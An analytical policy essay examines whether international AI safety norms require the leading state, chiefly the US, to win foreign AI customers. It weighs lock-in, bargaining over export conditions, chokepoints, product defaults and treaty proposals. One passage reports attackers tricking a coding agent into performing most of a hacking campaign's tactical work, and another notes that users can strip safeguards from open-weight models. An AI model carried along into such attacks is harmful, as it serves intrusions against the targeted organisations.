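# Whether International AI Safety Norms Depend on Competitive AI Deployment Abroad

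## The question and the terms it uses

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how states and companies should build, release and use artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. A few are legally binding, but most rest on promises and habit, and hardly any hold in every country. According to one influential view, safety norms will not hold worldwide unless the leading state, currently the United States, also competes to supply AI to other countries (foreign deployment). The reasoning is that countries will adopt American rules if they buy American chips, cloud services and models, but not if they buy Chinese ones.

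The US government has made this view official policy. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". John Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the idea to Southeast Asia. He expects the United States to lose its ability to shape AI norms there if it fails to outdo China in local presence and partnerships. The Chinese government also seems to see deployment abroad as a way to spread its standards. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, it supports freely downloadable models partly because they bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

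None of these statements is specifically about safety. A country could fully adopt American software formats and cloud contracts without adopting any rules about testing dangerous models. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) do make the connection to safety in *The Other AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They expect American companies that build data centres abroad to strengthen security requirements there and establish safeguards against misuse.

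### Four versions of the claim

People who dispute the claim often have different versions of it in mind. Foreign deployment might be necessary for worldwide safety norms, merely helpful, irrelevant, or harmful.

Lee's version comes close to claiming that competitive deployment abroad is strictly necessary for international safety norms, which makes it the easiest version to refute. A single safety norm that took firm hold in countries the leading state did not supply would refute it, at least for norms of that sort. Support would have to come from norms that repeatedly failed to spread beyond the supplier's market or lapsed once a rival took over that market.

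Lu and Winter-Levy make a weaker claim, that American technical standards in foreign data centres give Washington "a seat at the table" when other governments write rules on data security, privacy and model safety, a better view of what those countries are developing, and a way to deny adversaries access. All of that could be true while norms also spread by other routes. Supporting evidence would show that buyers of American AI adopt safety rules sooner, or more fully, than similar countries that buy elsewhere. Similar countries are hard to find because American allies tend to buy American and to sign statements that Washington backs, and they might do both even if neither affected the other. Setting rules can also increase sales. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that sets standards helps its own companies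 keep an edge in foreign markets. If they are right, market share and rule-writing would go together even where sales had no influence on the rules.

International safety norms could still succeed even if foreign deployment is irrelevant to them. In the ABC News report *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), hopes for any global approach rest on the US and Chinese governments, and it is not obvious why they would need customers in third countries before they could agree. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, questions the mechanism by which deployment would matter. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he doubts that infrastructure carries its maker's values abroad, and he quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet failed to liberate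 China, Russia or Iran. If deployment is irrelevant, the data would show that norms follow something else, such as membership of an agreement or the wish to sell into a strict market, and that who supplied the technology makes no difference once that is accounted for.

Competition to deploy AI abroad could do harm in two ways. First, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes a camp in Washington that fears large chip exports will turn a two-country race into one among three, four or more, with less room for any of them to test their systems properly. Second, the contest for customers gives governments and companies a reason to put off rules. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict models that anyone can download, arguing that American leadership needs an open ecosystem. More than 100 companies signed,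 according to *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026). The letter is evidence that companies use competition as an argument against a safety rule, but not that the argument prevailed. Stronger evidence of harm would be a supplier that dropped its safety conditions to win a sale, or a new country that reached the frontier on imported chips.

A single deal can do both good and harm. For example, a data centre in the Gulf might bring American security practices to a country that lacked them, but also give that country the means to join the AI race.

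### Terms

A norm can be an unwritten expectation, such as the expectation that a developer will test a new model for dangerous abilities and publish the results. This norm is far from universal. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A safety agreement is narrower than a norm because it is an explicit commitment between states or companies to limit, test, monitor or report on AI. One example is the set of voluntary commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul, which Lawfare describes. A technical standard is a specification that products or procedures must meet, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Many technical standards have nothing to do with safety,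 which is one reason to be careful with sentences that pair "standards" with "norms".

The AI stack is the set of layers that make up a working AI system. The official American list, in the White House's 2025 executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, covers chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, networking, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications for particular uses such as healthcare or farming. A hospital assistant that runs on an American model, in an American company's data centre with Nvidia chips, would have an entirely American stack. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that even with this list, he found a great deal of confusion about the term inside and outside government. Real systems also mix layers from different countries. Ding's example is the American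 company Perplexity, which lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. So the answer to whose AI a country uses can differ from layer to layer.

Compute means the specialised chips, such as Nvidia's, and the data centres that companies use to train and run AI. The American advantage is widest in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

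A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Claude Fable 5.2 as of December 2026. An open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is one whose weights are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer or withdraw the product, but nobody can recall public weights once others have copied them.

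### The contest at the end of 2026

The strongest models are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months, though estimates of the gap differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind after tests in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by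 eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two comparisons used different models and tests, so they do not show that the gap shrank from eight months to three. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Most other countries buy their AI from abroad. Even advanced economies such as Japan, India and Canada control neither the compute nor the model weights their plans depend on, as AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out. American companies are stronger in infrastructure. In mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 59% of the world's capacity in very large data centres, by Lu and Winter-Levy's figures. Chinese companies compete on price, typically charging 20 to 40% less than American ones for cloud services in Southeast Asia, and they give many of their models away. Singapore's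 national AI programme is building its main model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. The US government has responded with the American AI Exports Program, which backs sales of complete AI packages with federal financing. The American and Chinese governments are also exploring ways to manage AI's risks together while courting the same partners in Southeast Asia, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes. Many buyers would rather not choose between the two countries, and according to Lawfare, no country is likely to win outright because adopters hedge too deliberately.

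### Leading and selling

A frontier lead means having the most capable models, which is different from having the most foreign users. Participants in the debate often attribute the effects of one to the other.

Anthropic's paper shows how easily this happens. It divides the competition with China into four fronts, among them "intelligence" (who has the most capable models) and "global distribution" (whose AI stack the world economy runs on), and it ranks intelligence first while denying that intelligence is enough. So far the distinction is clear. But in the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, American AI is also the backbone of the global economy, and democracies set the rules. With both advantages present, the scenario cannot show which of them did the work. Where the paper does give a mechanism, it is mostly the lead: a long one provides "breathing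 room" for setting rules, and it improves the prospects for engaging China on safety. Neither effect requires a single foreign customer. (Ding is not convinced that a larger American lead makes anyone safer in the first place. Anthropic, for its part, sells frontier models and would gain commercially from most of what it recommends.)

A country can lead in AI capability without leading in deployment abroad. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, warns that the United States could build the most advanced systems and still lose the global market. Lu and Winter-Levy describe the same outcome, with American products ahead at the frontier and "good enough" Chinese ones dominant in much of the developing world. Washington briefly created a version of this situation in 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models and then reversed the order.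 While the order was in force, the models were no less capable, but foreigners could not use them. Technology executives warned that the episode might undercut the government's own sales pitch abroad, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*.

A lead and a large foreign market also offer different kinds of influence. A leader can spend longer on testing without being overtaken, and other developers watch what it does. A supplier can practise conditionality, which means selling only to buyers who accept stated rules, and it can cut off those who break them. The two reinforce each other, since better models attract customers and foreign revenue pays for research, but each needs its own evidence. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was leading China and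 that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. His reply is an example of the race at the frontier working against regulation, but it isn't evidence about whether selling AI to Indonesia does the same.

Writing the rules is a third thing again. The European Union has a detailed AI law and builds few of the strongest models.

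### Who has to comply

Safety norms also differ in how many actors must keep them, and this probably matters more to the answer than anything else.

Rules on building frontier models, such as a promise not to train a more capable system until the current one has passed certain tests, apply to very few companies. These are the three American leaders and a handful of pursuers, nearly all in the United States and China. Anthropic calls China the only other country with well-resourced, highly talented AI labs chasing the frontier. Such a promise doesn't apply to a government that only buys AI, so it is hard to see why these rules would require foreign deployment. The plausible effects are indirect. Foreign revenue helps pay for the next model, and exported chips could create new builders whom the promise would then have to cover. But a supplier could also make restraint a condition of selling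 the chips. Winter-Levy reports proposals to sell compute only to countries that agree to report AI incidents and guard model weights against theft.

Rules on releasing and securing models must reach dozens of developers, and one defector can undo the restraint of all the others. Gul's list of Chinese companies with their own models includes Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Competition for foreign users could well increase that risk. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) credits open release and low prices with speeding the worldwide uptake of Chinese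 AI, and an American company that wants those users back has a reason to publish weights of its own. However, the Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may sort open-weight models into tiers and govern them accordingly, because of security risks it sees for itself. A norm on release would then have advanced in China without any American sale.

Rules on use have to work in every country, because every country has police forces, schools and hospitals that may run AI. The case for foreign deployment is strongest for these rules. A cloud provider can limit or withdraw computing power, which is part of why Lu and Winter-Levy want American export promotion to concentrate on the cloud and on models. But the buyer's own government writes the law that its police must follow, and a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no supplier to answer to. Buyers also have an outside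 option, which is whatever they can get from someone else if they refuse the first supplier's conditions. How much a supplier can demand depends roughly on how much better its product is than that alternative, and for a school timetable or a tax helpline, a free Chinese model may already be good enough.

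## Theoretical arguments that shaping the rules requires supplying the technology

A supplier of AI could influence another country's rules in at least five ways. It can tie customers to its products, attach conditions to a sale, watch how customers use the technology, threaten to cut them off, and ship products whose default settings reflect its preferences. Advocates of competing abroad usually rely on several of these methods at once. But the methods work at different layers of the AI stack, and some would do much more for safety norms than others.

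### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when the cost of switching ties a buyer to its first supplier. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the classic economic account, imagines customers arriving one at a time in random order to choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose a customer prefers A by 10 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. The customer will still choose B if it is more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, even if A would have served them better in the long run. Which technology gets ahead can depend almost entirely on which customers happen to arrive first.

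Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that customers want to join the network they think will be large, so a company can win because people expect it to. They also found that companies with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with those of smaller rivals, since compatibility would let the rivals' customers share the benefits.

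Lu and Winter-Levy apply this reasoning to cloud services and data centres. A country that leaves an established provider has to pay for new infrastructure and software and retrain its workforce, so the first supplier may keep that customer for a long time and sell it further products. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, therefore treats lasting path dependence as what America needs to export. If lock-in is strong, timing matters too. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, urges the United States to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. Patrick Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, describes the same mechanism as a danger when the exporter is China.

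Lock-in is probably strong for data centres and weaker for models. A building full of Nvidia chips stays where it is for years, but a company that uses an American model over the internet can often replace it with a Chinese one by changing a little software. Even strong lock-in explains only why a country keeps buying. For the country to copy the seller's rules as well, the seller has to ask it to.

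### Conditions and the buyer's alternative

A supplier that practises conditionality can demand only so much before the buyer turns to its outside option. A simple bargaining model, with made-up numbers, shows where that limit lies. A leader, L, sells AI with conditions attached, and a rival, R, sells AI with none. The buyer compares what each product is worth to it (v) with its price (p), and accepts the leader's conditions if they cost it no more than

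c* = (vL − pL) − (vR − pR)

Suppose the leader's product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70, while the rival's is worth 80 and costs 55. The buyer gains 30 from the leader's product and 25 from the rival's, so c* is 5. The buyer will accept conditions such as security inspections if they cost it 5 or less. If the rival cuts its price to 45, the buyer gains 35 from the rival's product, and c* falls to −5. The leader's product is still better, but without a subsidy the leader loses the sale even if it imposes no conditions. A subsidy of 5 would only make the two offers equal. To attach conditions that cost the buyer 5, the leader or its government would have to pay 10.

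The example is more realistic than it looks, since the rival needed a price cut of less than a fifth to eliminate the leader's bargaining power. Chinese policy banks also typically lend without demanding economic or political reforms, as Lu and Winter-Levy note, although the loans may carry unstated expectations about foreign policy. According to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), African developers choose AI models based on affordability, access and agency. Affordability corresponds to price in the theoretical model. Agency makes conditions harder to accept, because a developer who cares about control will count any outside rule as a drawback.

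A frontier lead helps the leader by raising vL, but only with buyers who need frontier performance. Export controls that keep the rival's chips scarce also help the leader, by lowering vR.

Lock-in changes the calculation after the sale. If the buyer has already installed the leader's system and switching would cost 12, the leader can impose conditions costing up to 7 without losing the buyer, even though the rival charges less. Lock-in could therefore give the leader influence over rules, so a careful buyer would ask for a discount or written guarantees before signing.

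The kind of safety condition a supplier sets also matters. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger study how a dominant power, or "hegemon", uses trade and finance to influence other countries. They find that it builds power by exploiting the difference between how much a demanded action burdens the target and how much the hegemon values it. By that logic, the most promising safety conditions burden the buyer little and are valuable to everyone else. Protecting model weights from theft may qualify, since the buyer also wants a secure data centre. Limits on police surveillance probably don't, at least for the governments that most want to use it.

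*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls already work as a form of conditional access, and that governments could extend them to safety by having chipmakers build tamper-resistant monitoring modules into their hardware. Regional bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would check compliance, so buyers would not have to submit to inspectors from the supplier's government. The paper identifies getting chipmakers to agree as the main difficulty.

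### Watching and cutting off

The theory behind surveillance and supply cuts comes from *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). They argue that global networks of money and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where others are already connected. A state with authority over a hub can learn from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

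One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT to go after organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

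SWIFT's history fits poorly with the view that a state must win customers to gain this kind of power, because SWIFT was never an American product. Banks from several countries founded it as a cooperative based near Brussels, partly because they did not want to depend on a system that a single New York bank was building. The United States drew its power from its legal and political reach over SWIFT, and it needed European agreement to use the system as a chokepoint.

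A government also needs laws that let it use a hub. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States could collect enormous amounts of internet data but lacked the domestic institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. American AI policy has had a similar gap. Export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Although American chips dominated those data centres, Washington had little control over who trained models there.

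The market for AI chips has the hubs that the theory requires. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy*, Nvidia has an estimated 88% of the world market for AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. But a country that loses access to one AI model can download another, so the market for models looks more like the oil market, which Farrell and Newman say has too many sellers for anyone to control.

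Watching is the more useful of the two powers for everyday safety. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers had tricked its coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using a model that it controlled. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen what they were doing.

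But buyers know that suppliers can watch them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much foreign data the agency was collecting through American networks. The revelations made it harder for the United States to defend its formal authority over ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, and it gave up that authority in 2016. In that case, the United States lost some of its influence over the network's rules by exploiting its central position in the network.

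The ability to detect hackers or cut off an enemy is not enough to create a norm, because a supplier can do either without persuading any third government to change its laws. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) identifies this gap in the theory, which explains why controlling a hub gives a state leverage but not how outside pressure works through another country's domestic politics to change its policy.

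### Defaults

AI products come with built-in rules, such as which requests a chatbot refuses and which subjects it avoids, and many customers will never change them. Lu and Winter-Levy worry that small design choices in Chinese models could gradually improve China's image abroad without any open propaganda. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* likewise describes US-China competition as partly a contest over which information controls and modes of governance spread with AI systems.

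The same mechanism could spread safety practices. If a ministry buys a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, it gets that safeguard without anyone having to negotiate it. But this benefit is fragile. The ministry might not notice the safeguard, let alone expect it from other suppliers, and would lose it by switching to a model without one. Users of open-weight models can also remove safeguards themselves.

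Wong and Fedasiuk describe how buying Chinese technology might lead a country to adopt Chinese AI rules. A government with little regulatory experience buys cheap Chinese products, takes advice from Chinese consultants and fills its data centres with Huawei equipment. When it needs AI regulations, Chinese ones are the convenient choice, and those regulations then favour the next round of Chinese products. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, which is consistent with this account but doesn't show that exports caused the agreements. The Chinese rules that concern Wong and Fedasiuk, such as audits of training data and registries of approved algorithms, are largely about political control. A country could adopt rules like those without ever testing a model for dangerous abilities.

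It is less clear what rules would come with American products. The 2025 executive order on AI exports calls for worldwide adoption of American "governance models". Okolo (2026) objects in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for others to adopt. A foreign buyer would get the policies of the company that made the product, and the company could change them later.

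### How the advocates combine these arguments

Lu and Winter-Levy make the fullest case that supplying technology brings influence. Their Carnegie article starts from a temporary American advantage. As of July 2025, only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities, and China could not make enough for itself. They want the US government to help American companies sell cloud services and models in a few large emerging markets while this advantage lasts, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, buyers would align with American export controls, meet security standards for data centres and remove Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems.

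Only the security standards are clearly safety rules in the relevant sense. Export controls and hardware removal mainly aim to keep China out, though export controls could also limit who can build dangerous models. The article gives good reasons to think that supplying cloud services would bring Washington some influence, but it offers much less explanation of why Washington would use that influence for safety.

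Anthropic gives less weight to foreign sales than to the American lead in frontier AI, partly because it regards capability as a main driver of which models foreign customers adopt. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread widely, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap and customers can run the models on their own premises. This gives Beijing significant influence over those markets. In the optimistic scenario, the American lead attracts partners, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets global norms.

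These scenarios describe what Anthropic expects, not what has happened. The company's commercial interest is clearest in its call for "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the argument. Its ranking of intelligence above distribution is a bigger problem for the claim that foreign deployment is necessary. If better models attract both customers and diplomatic partners, the customers may add little influence of their own.

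Wong and Fedasiuk explain how rules could in turn affect sales. If many countries adopted Chinese-style rules on training data and political content, Chinese products would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version for each country, leave the market, or censor its product and take the blame at home. Google has faced this choice in China. It entered in 2006 with a censored search engine and withdrew in 2010, and a plan to return collapsed in 2018 after its employees revolted.

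If Wong and Fedasiuk are right, selling more chips is not a sufficient response. They want Washington to join the multilateral bodies that it now treats as an obstacle, and to look for common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore and India. Fedasiuk still supports exports, and argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (2026) that America should export its advanced computing power to countries other than China. But their proposal assumes that a state can gain influence by joining the negotiations before it has won the customers. The Chinese government may have reached a similar view. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) describes its AI diplomacy as moving from exporting infrastructure and technical standards towards a broader effort to rewrite global rules and institutions.

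### Objections and replies

Many buyers refuse to depend on one supplier. Malaysia has said it wants to work with both the United States and China on AI, and Okolo expects other countries to do the same. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) describes ASEAN as dealing with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on practical skills, without fully adopting anyone's approach. A country with two working suppliers can switch between them easily, and so avoids most of the lock-in that is supposed to give the first supplier its power.

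Lu and Winter-Levy accept this. They reply that if Washington insisted on exclusive partners, it might have to settle for small countries such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. They would rather tolerate some Chinese technology in Indonesia or Brazil and ask for narrow commitments. That is sensible bargaining, and it fits the model above, in which a buyer with a good alternative will accept only undemanding conditions. However, it also concedes a lot, because supplying technology on those terms might lead to better data-centre security but probably not to a national law on AI safety.

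Threats to cut supply create a different problem by encouraging customers to look elsewhere. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its overall reliance on foreign chips. They think the greater danger to American power is that allies will reconsider their own reliance, since they are better able to build alternatives. The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models gave allies a reason to reconsider. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their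 resources regionally.

Advocates can reply that few customers have an alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They consider full independence unrealistic for all but a handful of states.

Full independence may not be necessary, though. In a 2024 version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger found that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as its share of a market approaches 100%. Going from 90% to nearly all of the market therefore adds far more power than going from 50% to 60%. Because a modest second source removes much of a dominant supplier's power, an open-weight model somewhat worse than the American one could be enough.

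Advocates can draw a better reply from the 2026 version of the theory, in which Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon can gain by committing to limit its own coercion, since countries will then join its network more willingly. For AI, this would mean binding promises not to cut off customers who follow the agreed rules. Washington would have to make such promises believable after June 2026 and give up some of its freedom to deny access, which Lu and Winter-Levy count among the benefits of supplying the world.

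The objection most relevant to safety is that competition for customers gives suppliers a reason to drop their safety conditions. In the bargaining model, a supplier that cuts its price by 5 loses 5. If it instead drops a safety condition that costs the buyer 5, the buyer gains just as much and the supplier loses nothing, at least until something goes wrong. Governments can face the same temptation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), states that give up safety oversight accept permanent risks in exchange for a temporary lead.

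Leicht's partial answer is that a seller who wants to keep customers for decades has to give them something that works, or they will turn to China later. This is a good reason to expect useful products, but a product can be useful to its buyer and still be dangerous to everyone else. Anthropic's answer is that a large lead eases competitive pressure, but a company can be far ahead in capability and still have to compete for every contract in Indonesia.

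Public money answers the objection more directly, because a government can pay the extra 10 in the example and keep the safety conditions that a company on its own would drop. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a related case for government involvement, arguing that companies left to themselves may sell to the most lucrative partners instead of the most strategic ones. But a government that cares more about keeping Chinese companies out than about safety has the same reason as a company to drop the conditions. Rival suppliers could also agree to set the same conditions, or a large market could demand them of every seller, and neither approach depends on one country winning the most customers.

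## Theoretical arguments that rules can spread without competing abroad

Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and many steps in making the chips they need have only one to three suppliers worldwide. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could therefore focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. On this argument, it hardly matters who has the most foreign customers. If those companies and their governments kept an agreement not to train a dangerous model, it would protect Kenya and Indonesia whether they bought American AI, Chinese AI or none.

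### Which countries have to take part

How far the argument reaches depends on what kind of public good safety is. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

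The level of a public good is set by the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and by the largest under a best-shot rule. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The flood comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built. The research group AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of defending the Earth against an asteroid as a best shot, which one capable country can do for everybody.

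Some safety work needs only one developer to succeed. If one company found a reliable way to keep powerful models under control and published it, every other developer could use it. Restraint in building dangerous models comes closer to requiring every developer to take part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

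Counting programmes exaggerates the problem, though. A research group without a very large number of chips cannot build a frontier model, just as a landowner with no coastline on Hirshleifer's island cannot let the sea in. Suppose American companies take precautions worth 8 on a ten-point scale, Chinese companies 7, and a new company in the Gulf 3. If the Gulf company has enough chips to reach the frontier, everyone's protection is 3, the lowest of the three. If it doesn't, protection is 7, regardless of what the Gulf states buy. A third country affects everyone's protection only once it can build a frontier model or hosts someone who is building one.

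Rules on how AI is used don't fit this pattern, because an agreement between the United States and China about training runs would not govern how the Kenyan police use facial recognition.

The group of capable builders can also grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It estimates that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They conclude that the two governments would have to start the agreement and then extend it to everyone.

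### Common conditions and market access

In the earlier bargaining example, the buyer gained 30 from the leader's product and 25 from the rival's, so the leader could impose conditions that reduced the buyer's gain by at most 5. Now suppose the leader and the rival sign a supplier agreement, in which competing suppliers attach the same conditions to their exports, and the shared condition reduces the buyer's gain by 10. The buyer now gains 20 from the leader's product or 15 from the rival's, and it faces the condition whichever it chooses.

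If the rival then cuts its price by 10, the buyer would gain 20 by buying from the leader and 25 by buying from the rival. The leader therefore loses the sale, but the condition still applies. Without an agreement, the same price cut left the leader unable to impose any condition.

Each supplier can gain by cheating. Before the price cut, a rival that quietly waived the condition would raise the buyer's gain from 15 to 25 and take the customer from the leader. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points to existing export-control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose "no undercut" policy stops a buyer from shopping around for a more willing exporter.

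A source outside the agreement limits what its members can demand. Suppose a free open-weight model gives the buyer a gain of 22 with no conditions attached. At the original prices, the buyer would choose it over the two suppliers, who offer gains of 20 and 15. The suppliers could then impose only a condition that reduced the buyer's gain by less than 8, the difference between 30 and 22. After the rival's price cut, that limit rises to 13, so the buyer would again accept the condition that takes away 10. The cheaper rival strengthens the rule only if it keeps the agreement, and would destroy the rule if it operated outside it.

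A market-access rule, which foreign companies or states must follow to sell into a market, can work without AI exports. Suppose the leader sells no AI abroad, but a country that breaks the rule loses access to a market worth 12. That country will accept any rule that costs it up to 12, no matter who supplies its AI and even if it runs a free model. If a second market worth 8 adopts the same rule, the limit rises to 20. Because the influence comes from buying other countries' goods, the rule does not work on a country that exports little to those markets. The importing government must also be able to tell who is complying.

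### What the proposals ask of countries that only buy AI

Trager and colleagues combine the two mechanisms. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could ban exports of chips and models to those countries. The organization could make enforcing both bans a requirement for certification. Governments would then have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they usually have to find the political will to punish one.

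The model is civil aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country fails to meet international safety standards, regardless of who built the aircraft.

Under this plan, a country that only buys AI would still need laws to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than perhaps 1,000 chips. A government that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would have to impose any penalties itself. The importing country would also have a reason to buy AI from certified countries, since using uncertified AI might shut its goods out of large markets. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot easily tell which model helped to design a shirt. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical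 products.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on access to chips alone. A country could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had found it compliant with agreed safeguards. The most important exporters are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a country that refused, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. A country that wanted a large data centre would have to regulate frontier AI at home and keep track of its chips, while one that rented AI over the internet would have few obligations. Belfield expects big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the arrangement. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes a similar bargain that also offers technical help to countries that sign.

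Both chip plans depend partly on foreign deployment. Withholding chips works only on countries that want to buy them, so the exporters must stay well ahead of Huawei. But the plans do not require American models or cloud services to win customers in Indonesia.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would apply above a set amount of training compute. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risk was unacceptable. A country whose companies only run models built by others would have few duties.

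Which countries those are depends on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One modern AI chip could carry out 10²¹ operations in about a month, so a treaty with that threshold would cover university laboratories in many countries with little or no AI industry.

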